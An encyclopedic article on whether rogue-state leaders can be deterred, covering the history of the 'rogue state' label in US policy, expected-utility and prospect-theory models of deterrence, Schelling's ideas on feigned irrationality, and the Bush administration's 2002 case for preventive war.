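# The claim that rogue-state leaders cannot be deterred, and its historical record

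## Deterrence, preventive war and the label "rogue state"

"Rogue state" is a label that United States officials have used since the early 1990s for hostile, repressive governments that they accuse of sponsoring terrorism and seeking nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the administration of George W. Bush argued that the threat of retaliation had restrained the Soviet Union but might not restrain the leaders of such states, so the United States had to stop their weapons programmes first. This argument became part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. Its opponents answered that these leaders want above all to stay alive and in power, so threats work on them as on anyone else. Others took the middle position that the leaders care about survival but may misjudge how their enemies will react, or take more risks once they have nuclear weapons. The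 dispute has since recurred in American policy on North Korea and Iran, including the war with Iran that began in February 2026, and some writers now make a similar argument about projects to build advanced AI.

### Threats, defences and first strikes

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from doing something by making it expect to end up worse off if it tries. In *Slocombe on National Missile Defense System, October 13*, Slocombe (1999), then the Pentagon's head of policy, told Congress that the opponent's calculation has two sides. Retaliation increases the harm an attacker can expect to suffer, and defences lower the chance that the attack achieves anything. Roughly, suppose a leader expects an attack to succeed with probability *p* and values success at *G*, and expects retaliation with probability *q* and a resulting loss of *C*. The attack looks worthwhile only if *pG* is larger than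 *qC*.

Deterrence by punishment acts on *q* and *C*. The standard example is the American promise, throughout the Cold War, to answer a Soviet nuclear strike with one of its own. Deterrence by denial acts on *p*. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* compares it to fitting a car with cameras and anti-theft devices so that a thief tries an easier one. Nakao's *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (2019) presents a formal model of how a defender should divide its resources between the two methods. In the model, denial disrupts the attacker's military forces, while punishment damages civilian life. That difference matters for dictators. A ruler who cares little about civilian suffering will disregard a punishment that falls mainly on civilians, but he still wants his attack to succeed, and he may care a great deal about a punishment aimed at himself.

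Compellence, the use of threats to make an opponent do something or undo something it has already done, requires more of the opponent than deterrence does. In the 1990s the United Nations used sanctions to press Libya to hand over two suspects in the bombing of Pan Am flight 103, and Libya handed them over in 1999. A government that gives way like this does so in public, which is why successful coercion is easy to observe, as an analysis from the Atlantic Council points out. Successful deterrence cannot be observed in the same way, because an opponent that does not attack may have been held back by the threat or may never have meant to attack. Most of the historical cases in this dispute are ambiguous for this reason.

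Preemptive and preventive attacks are both first strikes. A preemptive attack comes when the opponent's own attack is about to begin. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed near the border, though historians disagree about whether Egypt was going to attack. A preventive attack comes earlier, to stop a danger that might arise later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive because the reactor had not yet started up and an Iraqi bomb was years away at best.

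Many lawyers read the UN Charter's right of self-defence as permitting preemption, the use of force against an imminent attack, but few extend it to preventive war, which is meant to stop an attack that might come years later. According to *Bush and Preventive War* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, all American presidents have reserved the right to preempt an imminent threat, and in June 2002 Bush also claimed a right to disarm a foe whose weapons could threaten the country later. His officials called this "preemption" too, notably in the National Security Strategy of September 2002, and the loose usage has confused the debate ever since.

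The case for preventive war depends largely on whether a hostile ruler would still respond to threats after he had built a nuclear weapon. If he would, a war to stop him from building it is much less worthwhile, but if he would not, waiting is dangerous.

### From pariahs to "backlash states"

In the 1970s some political scientists used the term "pariah states" for a different set of countries from the later "rogue states", namely Israel, South Africa, Taiwan and South Korea. All four sought nuclear weapons, and all but South Africa were American allies with hostile neighbours. The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders points out in *Setting Boundaries* (2006) that the term described a predicament, not a policy of casting those states out. The State Department listed sponsors of terrorism separately, under a 1979 law. Ronald Reagan was referring to terrorism in 1985 when he spoke of attacks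 from "outlaw states" by "misfits, loony tunes, and squalid criminals", as quoted in the American Foreign Relations encyclopedia entry *Post–cold War Policy*. Officials combined the charges of terrorism and WMD into a single category only after the Cold War.

In April 1991, weeks after the Gulf War, General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Army Times, "I'm running out of demons. I'm running out of villains." He said he was down to Fidel Castro of Cuba and Kim Il Sung of North Korea. Powell was arguing that it was safe to cut military spending, although critics of that spending like to quote the remark as an admission that the armed forces needed new threats to justify themselves. According to The Seattle Times' *Powell* (1991), he was defending a plan to reduce the military budget by 3 percent in each of the next five years, and he said he would be "very surprised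 if another Iraq occurred". The newspaper added that planners still had to justify a large army and a budget of nearly $300 billion.

Michael Klare, a scholar of defence policy, argued in a 1995 book summarised by Saunders that "rogues" emerged as a class of threat during the search for a new strategy. After the Gulf War, he argued, they took a central place in American planning and filled what Senator Sam Nunn had called a "threat blank".

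Les Aspin, Bill Clinton's first secretary of defense, turned the idea into a programme. In a speech on 7 December 1993, printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Counterproliferation Initiative* (1993), he said that the nuclear danger had changed from thousands of Soviet warheads to "perhaps a handful of nuclear devices" held by rogue states or even terrorists. He counted more than twenty countries that had or were developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. He argued that diplomacy and export controls would not stop all of them, so the armed forces had to prepare to fight opponents who had such weapons. His Defense Counterproliferation Initiative included bombs that could reach underground bunkers, better ways of hunting mobile missiles, defences against shorter-range missiles, and three times as many Pentagon experts at the intelligence agencies' Nonproliferation Center.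 *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995), a paper from the government's National Defense University, describes the initiative as adding a military dimension to a policy that had relied on persuasion and controls.

Aspin also explained why a rogue state would want the bomb. During the Cold War, the Soviet side had larger conventional forces in Europe, and the United States used nuclear weapons as what he called "the equalizer". Now the United States had the strongest conventional forces in the world, and its weaker enemies might use nuclear weapons to offset them. "We're the ones who could wind up being the equalizee," he said. He was describing a calculating opponent that understands deterrence well enough to use it against a stronger army.

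In a September 1993 speech, *From Containment to Enlargement*, Clinton's national security adviser Anthony Lake (1993) said that Americans no longer agreed on their country's role in the world now that the Cold War was over. The oil trade newsletter MEES reported a different passage of the speech under the headline *US Categorizes Iraq And Iran As "Backlash States"* (1993). Six months later, in the Foreign Affairs article *Confronting Backlash States*, Lake (1994) discussed the category in full and applied it to five regimes: Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya.

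Lake wrote that coercive cliques ran these countries, suppressing human rights and promoting radical ideologies. The countries often behaved aggressively, were building closer ties with one another, and showed a "chronic inability to engage constructively with the outside world". In his view, a siege mentality had led them to seek WMD and the missiles to carry them. Iran and Iraq troubled him most because they bordered the Persian Gulf. Lake thought the United States, as the only superpower, had a responsibility to contain all five and, by applying pressure selectively, "perhaps eventually transform" them. Such a policy assumes that the opponent responds to pressure.

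"Rogue" soon crowded out "backlash". Saunders counted the phrase "rogue state" once in the Congressional Record for 1987 and 77 times in 1999.

### Missile defence and the first official doubts

On 31 August 1998 North Korea tried to put a satellite into orbit on a Taepo Dong-1 missile. American intelligence had expected a launch, but not the missile's third stage, and the test showed real progress towards a weapon of intercontinental range. A new intelligence estimate followed in September 1999. Slocombe told Congress that, according to the estimate, the United States would within fifteen years most likely face intercontinental missiles from North Korea, probably from Iran and possibly from Iraq. The Clinton administration was by then designing a national missile defence, beginning with 100 interceptors in Alaska that could stop a few tens of warheads. To justify the plan, it had to explain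 why the threat of retaliation would not deter North Korea from using a handful of missiles when it had deterred the Soviet Union from using thousands.

Secretary of Defense William Cohen gave the most careful official answer in July 2000. In *US Defense Secretary NMD Testimony*, Cohen (2000) told the Senate that the case for missile defences rested not on a belief that these leaders were "utterly indifferent to the prospect of retaliation", but on the possibility that they would risk it in circumstances where more cautious leaders would not. He said that Saddam Hussein of Iraq and Kim Jong-il of North Korea had shown themselves indifferent to the suffering of their own people, and that they "value regime survival above all else". The second point is in tension with the first, since a ruler who puts his regime above everything has a great deal to lose in a war with the United States. Cohen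 worried most that a state would start a war with a neighbour in the mistaken belief that its missiles, by threatening American cities, would keep the United States out. A ruler would not have to be reckless to make that miscalculation. Interceptors would weaken the belief and make an attack "futile" as well as "fatal", so the United States could deter by denial as well as by punishment.

Clinton made a similar case five weeks later, in September 2000. In *Remarks at Georgetown University* (Clinton 2000), he said that the threat of overwhelming retaliation had kept Saddam Hussein from using WMD in the Gulf War and that American forces had deterred North Korea for 47 years. But he doubted whether deterrence would work in every future case. He said that a nuclear-armed state might fall apart and leave its missiles in unstable hands, a desperate government might think it could frighten the United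 States out of defending its allies, or terrorists might seize control, even briefly, of a country with nuclear weapons. He declined to deploy the system because only three of nineteen planned interception tests had taken place and the last two had failed.

The official position in 2000 was that deterrence worked on these leaders, though perhaps less reliably than on others. Critics doubted even that reservation. In the Arms Control Association's published discussion *Evaluating the Criteria for NMD Deployment*, one speaker called it "very far-fetched" to suppose that American power did not deter rogue states. The speaker argued that nuclear blackmail by a country as weak as North Korea would be "an act of madness" because it would invite a preemptive strike. The scholarly article *National Missile Defense* (2001) concluded that deterrence would probably work if the missile threat ever materialised,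 and that the United States should not deploy the system if this would seriously damage its relations with Russia and China.

Meanwhile the administration had dropped the label "rogue state". On 19 June 2000 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said in a radio interview that the government now used the term "states of concern". The government eased sanctions on North Korea the same day. Her spokesman, Richard Boucher, played down the change in the U.S. Department of State's *Daily Press Briefing* (2000). He said the old category had "outlived its usefulness" because some of the countries had begun to address American concerns, but that policy had not changed and the new name covered the same countries. When a reporter asked what the case for missile defence was if there were no more rogue states, he replied that some countries building missiles did not seem to be bound by the strategic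 stability that existed with Russia.

The new phrase barely outlasted the administration. Bush warned Congress of "tyrants and rogue nations" in February 2001, in an address that the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense* (2001) quotes with approval. On 1 May, in *Remarks at the National Defense University* (Bush 2001), he described the "least responsible states" as gripped by hatred of the United States and, in many cases, careless of their own people's lives, and said that "in such a world, cold war deterrence is no longer enough". He said this four months before the September 11 attacks, so the doubt about deterrence predated them, but they changed what the government proposed to do about it. In May 2001 Bush wanted missile defences alongside the threat of retaliation. By January 2002 he was calling Iran, Iraq and North Korea an "axis of evil", and preventive war was becoming declared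 policy.

### Who belonged on the list

No administration published criteria for calling a country a rogue state. In *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*, the foreign-policy scholar O'Sullivan (2000) found that the term had never been objectively defined, although it was commonly tied to four kinds of behaviour: pursuing WMD, supporting terrorism, abusing human rights and showing open hostility to the United States. Judged by those behaviours, the list of rogue states wrongly included some countries and omitted others.

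Cuba is the clearest case of a country wrongly labelled a rogue state. Litwak (2008) notes that it had no WMD programme. The entry in American Foreign Relations attributes the label entirely to the political influence of Cuban Americans, particularly the Cuban American National Foundation. Hoyt (2000), in *"Rogue States" and International Relations Theory*, argues more generally that most voters ignore a country that poses little danger, so a small group that cares intensely about it can influence policy more than its numbers would suggest.

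Washington left Pakistan off the list of rogue states because the two governments had long been close, even though Pakistan had nuclear weapons. As Saunders notes, it later became clear that Pakistan also had links to many of the states on the list. At the June 2000 briefing, a reporter asked Boucher whether Pakistan was a state of concern, and he answered that he was not trying to create new categories.

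Syria appeared on some lists of rogue states but not others. Lake did not name it, although it had ballistic missiles, sought WMD and had a history of sponsoring terrorism. American Foreign Relations attributes the omission to American hopes that Damascus would help in the Arab-Israeli peace process. In *Itching for a fight*, written after the 1996 bombing of an American military housing complex in Saudi Arabia, Klare counted five states that Washington considered rogues, with Syria in place of Cuba. Hoyt named both Syria and Cuba and added Sudan.

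Robert Litwak, who had served on the National Security Council staff, made this political selectivity central to *Rogue States and U.S. Foreign Policy*, the best-known book on the subject. He also argued that the policy kept American officials from adapting when circumstances changed, and that the country's main allies had rejected it. Congress had irritated those allies in 1996 by passing two laws that allowed sanctions on foreign companies investing in Cuba, Iran or Libya, which set off a trade dispute with the European Union. Saunders takes the episode to show that the United States could set the terms of the discussion but could not make other governments accept its account of who stood outside international society.

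These criticisms show that politics shaped the list, but not that the states' conduct was imaginary, and the critics mostly do not claim that it was. Saunders quotes Litwak's own judgement that, Cuba apart, the designation was "rooted in tangible external behavior of concern". The Pentagon may have needed a threat to justify its budget, as Klare argues, but Aspin reminded his audience that after the Gulf War the United States discovered an Iraqi nuclear programme much larger than it had known about.

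Defenders of the label point to that conduct. A Washington Institute study written during Bush's first term argued that words such as "rogue" and "outlaw" help to mobilise the public in democracies against states that really are seeking WMD, spreading long-range missiles and sponsoring terrorists. Its five examples were Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea, which answers the complaint about Cuba and half of the complaint about omissions. The study judged the benefits of such language significant and the drawbacks minimal.

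O'Sullivan agreed that the word "rogue" built domestic support for a hard line, but thought this was part of the problem. The word implied that a government was beyond rehabilitation, so officials who had used it in public found it hard to justify anything except punishment. The Clinton administration faced this difficulty with North Korea, when some in Congress called its 1994 agreement to freeze the country's nuclear programme appeasement. O'Sullivan proposed applying the term to particular acts, so that a government could escape it by stopping them.

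The Washington Institute study described the Bush administration's aim as rolling such states back "rather than simply deterring" them, but their record of misconduct is not enough to justify going beyond deterrence. Political scientists have since tested whether the labelled states start more conflicts than others, but none of the four behaviours on O'Sullivan's list measures how a leader responds to a threat. A cautious ruler might well engage in some of them. A government may sponsor terrorists because a deniable attack is less likely than an open one to bring retaliation, and it may seek nuclear weapons, as Aspin supposed, because it fears a stronger army.

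## What would make a leader impossible to deter

How a ruler responds to a threat depends on what he wants, how he feels about risk and what he expects his enemies to do. The theory of rational deterrence, which economists and political scientists developed during the Cold War, combines these factors in one comparison and so provides a fairly precise way to describe an undeterrable leader.

### The leader's gamble

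According to *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (Achen and Snidal, 1989), deterrence holds as long as a would-be attacker expects to do worse by attacking than by leaving things as they are. That expectation depends on his own estimates of the losses he would suffer in a war, whether he would win it, and how likely the other side is to retaliate.

In the simplest version an attack can end in two ways. The leader escapes punishment and keeps what he has gained, or the other side retaliates and he loses everything. Let *p* be his estimate of the chance of escaping punishment, and let *u* (for "utility") be the value he puts on an outcome. He attacks if

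*p*·*u*(gain) + (1 − *p*)·*u*(ruin) > *u*(status quo).

Suppose a leader values the gain from attacking at 100, the status quo at 60 and ruin at 0. If he is risk-neutral, he compares expected values, so he attacks if *p*, the chance of escaping punishment, is above 0.60. To deter him, the other side must convince him that the chance of punishment is at least 40 percent.

A risk-averse leader prefers a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average result. Taking the square root of each number represents this preference because it shrinks the large prize more than the moderate one. The status quo is then worth about 7.7 and the gain 10, so he attacks only if *p* is above about 0.77. A risk-acceptant leader prefers the gamble, which can be represented by squaring the numbers instead. The status quo is then worth 3,600 and the gain 10,000, so he attacks if *p* is above 0.36.

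If sanctions or a rebellion reduce the value of the status quo from 60 to 20, while the values of the gain and ruin stay the same, all three leaders become harder to deter.

| Leader | Attacks if *p* is above (status quo 60) | Chance of punishment needed to deter | Attacks if *p* is above (status quo 20) | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (*u* = √x) | 0.77 | 23% | 0.45 | 55% |
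| Risk-neutral (*u* = x) | 0.60 | 40% | 0.20 | 80% |
| Risk-acceptant (*u* = x²) | 0.36 | 64% | 0.04 | 96% |

In this example, deterring a risk-neutral leader in a bad position takes a more credible threat than deterring a risk-seeking one in a comfortable position, so a leader's circumstances can matter as much as temperament.

A threat must be more credible to deter a leader who likes risk, but it can still work. Even a leader so fond of gambling that he raises the value of each outcome to the tenth power would hold back if he thought punishment 99.4 percent certain. A leader is strictly undeterrable only if he values ruin at least as highly as the status quo. He then has nothing to lose by attacking, so making punishment more certain would not deter him.

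A leader may also be impossible to deter in a looser, practical sense, if no threat his opponents could credibly make would stop him. No government can make every threat 96 percent certain, especially when carrying it out would badly harm its own people. William Cohen was describing this practical difficulty in 2000 when he warned that rogue leaders might run risks that more cautious leaders would refuse. He did not suggest that they had nothing to lose.

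The curve of *u* also mixes how strongly a leader prefers one outcome to another with his attitude to risk, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Lebow and Stein (1989) note in *Rational Deterrence Theory* that a person's choices under risk depend on both. A leader who attacks on a 40 percent chance of escaping punishment may enjoy gambling, or he may want the prize very badly.

### Five meanings of "undeterrable"

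People who call a leader undeterrable may mean that he is irrational, willing to take risks, indifferent to death, misinformed, or convinced that his enemies will attack him whatever he does. These conditions affect his calculations differently, and outsiders can change some of them.

"Irrational" is the vaguest of these descriptions. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) rejected the idea of a single scale from complete rationality to complete irrationality. A decision-maker may have inconsistent values, calculate badly, fail to receive messages, or be subject to random influences. A government may also behave inconsistently because its members want different things. Schelling suggested that Hitler, the French parliament and the radar operators at Pearl Harbor might all have been irrational in different ways. A clearer warning may help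 deter a leader who misses messages, but it will do little to deter one whose aims change from day to day. None of these faults necessarily makes a leader aggressive, since a ruler who calculates badly may overlook an attack that would have been advantageous.

Outsiders easily mistake a misinformed leader for a risk-acceptant one. In *Strategic Rationality is Not Enough*, a study of Nazi Germany, David Jablonsky (1991) of the US Army War College points out that a leader may look reckless because he accepts a high risk, or because he sees a low risk where others see a high one. When Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, his army was so weak that he later doubted it could have held off the Poles. His generals were alarmed by what France could do, but Hitler considered what it was likely to do and correctly concluded that it would not fight. Before invading Poland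 in 1939 he told his commanders that "the men of Munich will not take the risk", but this time Britain and France declared war. In the formula, Hitler's *p* was high in both cases, so neither decision proves that he was unusually willing to gamble. More credible threats might have changed his estimate. Saddam Hussein's misjudgements raise the same question about belief and temperament.

A leader who is indifferent to death loses less by being destroyed. If the risk-neutral leader in the example gives his own destruction a value of 50 instead of 0, perhaps because he expects his cause to outlive him, his threshold falls from 0.60 to 0.20. If he gives it 60, no threat of destruction will restrain him, though he may still care about something else that an opponent can threaten. Beres and Chain, in *Israel and Iran at the eleventh hour* (2012), distinguish between a "crazy" state, which is wholly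 unpredictable, and an "irrational" one, which values some goals above national survival but still ranks its preferences in a stable order. They argue that an opponent can deter the second kind by finding out what it values most and threatening that. Their essay concerns Iran, whose clerical leaders, according to some writers, have a preference for martyrdom, but they do not explain how an opponent could credibly threaten a religious goal.

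Outsiders can also misjudge what a leader would consider ruin. Jablonsky notes that in 1973 the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat was willing to risk losing a war with Israel to improve his political position. Most Israelis could not see why anyone would start a war he did not expect to win, so they failed to anticipate the attack. Sadat did not want to be destroyed, but a limited war could benefit him politically even if his army lost.

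A leader who believes that his enemies will attack anyway has less reason to hold back. Suppose the risk-neutral leader puts the chance of an attack that would ruin him at two in three. Waiting is then worth a third of 60, or 20, and he will strike first if he thinks doing so gives him more than a 20 percent chance of escaping ruin. If he is certain that his enemies will destroy him, waiting is worth no more than ruin, and he meets the strict definition of an undeterrable leader, although he may be sane, well informed and desperate to live.

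Robert Jervis, in *Rational Deterrence* (1989), observes that many earlier wars began because leaders believed they were choosing between war now and war later. Jablonsky finds some of this thinking in Hitler's decision to invade the Soviet Union in 1941, along with long-held plans for conquest and very poor intelligence about Soviet strength. In 1942 Hitler said that if Germany had waited a decade or more, no country would have been stronger than Russia.

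A deterrent threat therefore usually needs to come with a promise not to attack if the opponent holds back. Schelling thought a theory of deterrence should answer, among other questions, whether someone who threatens damage must also guarantee to withhold it from an opponent who complies, or whether this depends on what each side stands to gain or lose. The promise matters a great deal to a ruler who thinks the United States intends to overthrow him whatever he does. If he does not believe the promise, stronger threats may make him more dangerous.

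### Dror's "crazy states"

The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror made an early attempt to treat the problem systematically in *Crazy States* (1971). He examined ideologically aggressive states that pursued goals others would consider irrational. He treated craziness as having several dimensions, including the content of a state's goals, its willingness to take risks, how well it matched means to ends, and its style of action. A state could be extreme on one dimension and ordinary on another, so it could pursue a crazy goal by highly effective means.

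What counts as "crazy" depends on who is using the word. The Middle East Forum's *Iran as a 'Crazy State'* describes what Dror called the convex mirror effect, the tendency to see another country as a small or distorted version of the United States. The essay is a polemic against the Iranian government, but it quotes Dror at some length. He most feared a "crazy martyr state" with nuclear weapons, and he considered responses ranging from occupying such a state to capitulating to it.

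Dror's dimensions correspond to different parts of the deterrence calculation. Goals determine the values of gain and ruin, and a taste for risk determines the shape of *u*. If a state matches means to ends badly, the calculation is a poor guide to its behaviour. An unfamiliar style makes a state's actions hard for others to predict, even if it would respond to threats. Only goals that make ruin acceptable, as those of a martyr state might, make a state strictly undeterrable.

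Jablonsky chose Hitler's Germany as his example of a crazy state and concluded that rational strategy was an inadequate guide to its conduct. But his evidence also shows Hitler holding back. In September 1940 Hitler postponed the invasion of England after his naval staff reported that Germany had not won control of the air over the Channel, a case of deterrence by denial. German scientists had developed tabun, a nerve gas that penetrated all known gas masks, but Hitler generally opposed using gas in battle and worried about Allied retaliation. He forbade his forces to move gas munitions beyond Germany's pre-war borders, to prevent accidental use. Late in the war, as his armies retreated, he ordered them not to blow up chemical dumps because the Allies might think Germany had started gas warfare.

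Fear of retaliation may not have been Hitler's only reason for not using gas against the Allies. Jablonsky calls any explanation conjecture, and mentions Hitler's own experience of a gas attack in 1918, the doubtful value of gas on the battlefield, and faulty intelligence that credited the Allies with superior chemical weapons. But the regime used poison gas to kill enormous numbers of people who could not retaliate. Its monstrous goals did not stop Hitler from considering whether the people he attacked could hit back.

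### Gambling to avoid a loss

The worked example treats each leader's attitude to risk as fixed. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that the same person may avoid risks in one situation and seek them in another. In an experiment they published in 1979, 80 percent of participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 percent chance of gaining 4,000. When they turned the gains into losses, 92 percent preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000.

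Prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their present position, and that losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) describes two situations in which people regularly take risks. They often gamble when the alternative is a sure loss, and they often prefer a small chance of a large prize to a guaranteed payment equal to the gamble's average value.

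The first pattern is more worrying for deterrence. If a normally cautious leader's position has fallen from 60 to 20 and he has accepted the change, he is still risk-averse, and his threshold in the table is about 0.45. If he still thinks of 60 as his rightful position, he sees holding back as accepting a loss of 40. He may then gamble to recover it, and his threshold could fall towards the risk-acceptant leader's 0.04. Economic pressure could therefore weaken deterrence both by making the status quo worse and by making the leader more willing to gamble.

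Prospect theory can also predict caution. Ruin is a loss too, so a leader may fear it more than the ordinary calculation suggests, and Tversky and Kahneman found that people tend to be cautious about small chances of a large loss. Even a doubtful nuclear threat could therefore be effective. The theory is hard to apply to a dictator because it is hard to know what he takes as his reference point, and a historian who knows that he attacked can always say afterwards that he felt he was losing. The experiments also asked people to choose between hypothetical sums of money, so the results may not apply to a leader choosing between war and the possible end of his rule.

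Lebow and Stein reached a related conclusion from historical cases, that leaders who take large risks for gain are relatively uncommon. They cite work that attributes Nikita Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 largely to a desire to avoid losses. If they are right, an opponent's fears may be a better guide than his ambitions to when he will attack.

### When it pays to seem mad

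A leader may also behave strangely on purpose. Schelling had heard that patients in mental hospitals sometimes got their way by threatening to cut their veins, and that some seemed to cultivate an indifference to punishment. He wrote that a man at the door who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money "if his eyes are bloodshot". He thought governments could gain in the same way.

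A leader who seems irrational can make others believe a threat that a sensible person would never carry out. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling recounts Khrushchev's outburst to the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959. If the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Khrushchev said, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Beres and Chain quote a similar idea from the Israeli general Moshe Dayan, who said that Israel must look like "a mad dog; too dangerous to bother".

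Seeming unable to understand threats can protect a leader from them, because there is little point in threatening someone who cannot understand. Mohammad Mosaddegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s, wept and wore pyjamas when he met foreign diplomats. According to Schelling, they could not tell whether he understood their warnings about what would happen to Iran if he did not give way in his dispute with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company.

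Pretending to be impulsive is dangerous for the leader of a weak state, because a stronger opponent that believes it cannot influence him may decide to remove him. American and British intelligence helped overthrow Mosaddegh in 1953, though oil and fear of communism mattered more than his manner. A ruler who persuades Washington that he does not fear retaliation also strengthens the argument for a preventive attack. Schelling doubted that the United States could keep up the pretense for long, because its government has to appear responsible.

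Some later theorists think feigned irrationality exposes a contradiction in Cold War deterrence theory. They use the game of Chicken, in which two states each choose whether to attack or hold back. Each state ranks winning first, mutual restraint second, giving way third and war last. Since each would rather give way than fight, a state that expects its opponent to behave rationally can attack and expect a concession, so mutual restraint is unstable. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* objects that theorists who explain the long nuclear peace with this game have to assume that leaders are rational when threatened and irrational when making threats. *Deterrence theory* (2010) and Zagare (2023) also criticise the older theory as inconsistent. In their alternative, a threat is credible only if the state making it would prefer fighting to giving way.

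The criticism is strong against a bluff but weaker against another tactic Schelling discussed, removing one's own freedom to retreat. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat that way, and choosing this in advance can be rational. Schelling admitted that a nuclear power would find it hard to make such a commitment convincing, because everyone expects it to reconsider before starting a nuclear war.

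Strange behaviour is poor evidence that a leader cannot be deterred, because he may be feigning irrationality, and a convincing act looks much like the real thing. Beres and Chain therefore advise Israel to establish, before it chooses a strategy, whether an apparently irrational enemy is only pretending.

### Whether the theory needs rational leaders

In January 1989 the journal *World Politics* published a debate about whether deterrence theory was consistent with what historians and psychologists had learned about real decisions. Several scholars had concluded that the theory had failed, because their detailed studies of crises found leaders who ignored warnings or misread their opponents.

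Achen and Snidal replied that the case studies were a biased test because researchers who study crises choose cases in which deterrence is already at risk of failing and leave out the quiet years in which nobody considered attacking. They also denied that the theory describes how leaders think. They disagreed with each other about whether leaders often make anything like an expected-utility calculation, but thought this did not matter as long as leaders behaved consistently with the theory's axioms. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage had compared this kind of behavior to that of an expert billiard player, who plays as if he knew the equations of motion without having studied them.

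Jervis found such comparisons with athletes of little help. A player practises the same shots thousands of times and sees at once whether he has missed, while a head of government makes far fewer decisions of any one kind, in much more complicated conditions, and rarely gets clear feedback. Jervis accepted that many of the case studies were compatible with some version of rational deterrence, but argued that others showed real inconsistency.

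Lebow and Stein were harsher, calling these theories accounts of "nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments". They cited Egypt's war minister, who estimated in May 1967 that Egyptian forces could cope if the US Sixth Fleet intervened on Israel's side. They asked whether Achen and Snidal would count this as disordered thinking outside the theory or as the sort of miscalculation that makes its predictions fail. They also complained that a theorist can make almost any decision look rational afterwards by adding an assumption about what the leader wanted or believed.

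*Deterrence theory* defends the assumption that leaders are rational by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. A leader is procedurally rational if he gathers information, compares the options and calculates carefully. He is instrumentally rational if he chooses the option he prefers, given the situation as he sees it. Deterrence theory requires only instrumental rationality. To show that a leader lacked it, a critic would have to prove that he deliberately acted against his own preferences, which is nearly impossible.

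The defence saves the theory, but it makes a leader's rationality a poor guide to whether he can be deterred. A leader who prefers martyrdom to staying in power can be instrumentally rational and still impossible to deter with threats to his life, while a muddled and inconsistent leader who is terrified of dying may be easy to deter. Officials who assume that a rational dictator will respond to threats and an irrational one will ignore them overlook what the dictator values and believes.

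Jervis's most useful point for the dispute is that the theory cannot answer those questions, because it takes a leader's values and beliefs as inputs. Researchers have to discover them from evidence about the particular leader. *Tailoring Deterrence* (Faris, 2025) argues from historical studies that policymakers need to do the same, because a government that assumes a generic rational opponent is likely to be surprised. Such evidence is scarce while a ruler is in power, since he has reasons to hide what he fears and exaggerate what he is willing to risk.

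## The case that rogue leaders cannot be trusted to be deterred

Bush and his officials treated uncertainty about hostile rulers as a reason to act early. They made the argument most fully in the National Security Strategy of September 2002, a policy statement that American presidents prepare for Congress. Its fifth chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, starts with a description of the character of rogue states and ends with a claimed right to attack them first.

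### From character to first strike

The White House said rogue states shared five traits. They brutalised their own people and squandered national wealth for the rulers' gain. They disregarded international law, threatened their neighbours and broke treaties. They were determined to acquire WMD, to use as threats or in attacks. They sponsored terrorism around the world, and they rejected basic human values and hated the United States. Most of this repeated the charges that O'Sullivan had found behind the label in 2000, but the White House made an important addition about motive. Aspin had supposed that a weak state might want the bomb to offset a stronger army, whereas the White House said these governments wanted it to carry out "aggressive designs".

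The White House argued that the Soviet Union, especially after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, had been a "generally status quo, risk-averse adversary", while the leaders of rogue states were "more willing to take risks, gambling with the lives of their people". That phrase covers both a ruler who will stake his own life and power on poor odds and one who risks only his subjects' lives and may be very careful with his own. Brutality at home is evidence of the second kind of ruler, who may still fear a punishment aimed at himself.

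The White House then argued that these leaders saw a different use for WMD. It said that such weapons had been a last resort in the Cold War, because using them risked the user's destruction, but were now "weapons of choice" with which a rogue state could intimidate or attack its neighbours, offset American conventional strength, and blackmail the United States into standing aside. Bush had given an example of such blackmail in May 2001, when he said that the world would have faced a very different situation in 1990 if Saddam Hussein had been able to use nuclear blackmail after invading Kuwait. A ruler who used a bomb for blackmail would be calculating much as Aspin had supposed, so this argument applies even if he is perfectly rational.

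The White House said that traditional deterrence "will not work" against terrorists who seek martyrdom and have no state to lose. Since some governments both sponsored terrorists and pursued WMD, a weapon might pass from a ruler who feared retaliation to a group that did not. WMD are also easy to hide, and an attacker can deliver them covertly and without warning. A state that attacked this way might hope nobody would trace the weapon back to it.

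Covert delivery is the most powerful part of the case because it might tempt even a cautious ruler. In the first section's comparison, an attack looks worthwhile if *pG* is larger than *qC*, and secrecy reduces *q*, the chance of retaliation. If *q* is zero, the size of the threatened punishment makes no difference. But when the punishment is severe, *q* has to be very small for an attack to look worthwhile. Suppose a ruler gives a covert attack an even chance of success and would lose a hundred times as much from retaliation as he would gain from success. He will hold back unless he puts the chance of being found out and punished below one in two hundred.

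Steinberg, O'Hanlon and Rice (2002), in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*, similarly thought Saddam Hussein was unlikely to risk his survival for a terrorist group that he could not control and whose aims he did not share, though they did not rule it out.

The last step is about timing. The visible preparations of armies, navies and air forces had usually shown that an attack was imminent, but a hidden weapon gives no such sign. The White House therefore wanted to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to what its enemies could do and intended to do. The United States would act, if necessary, even when it did not know where or when the attack would come.

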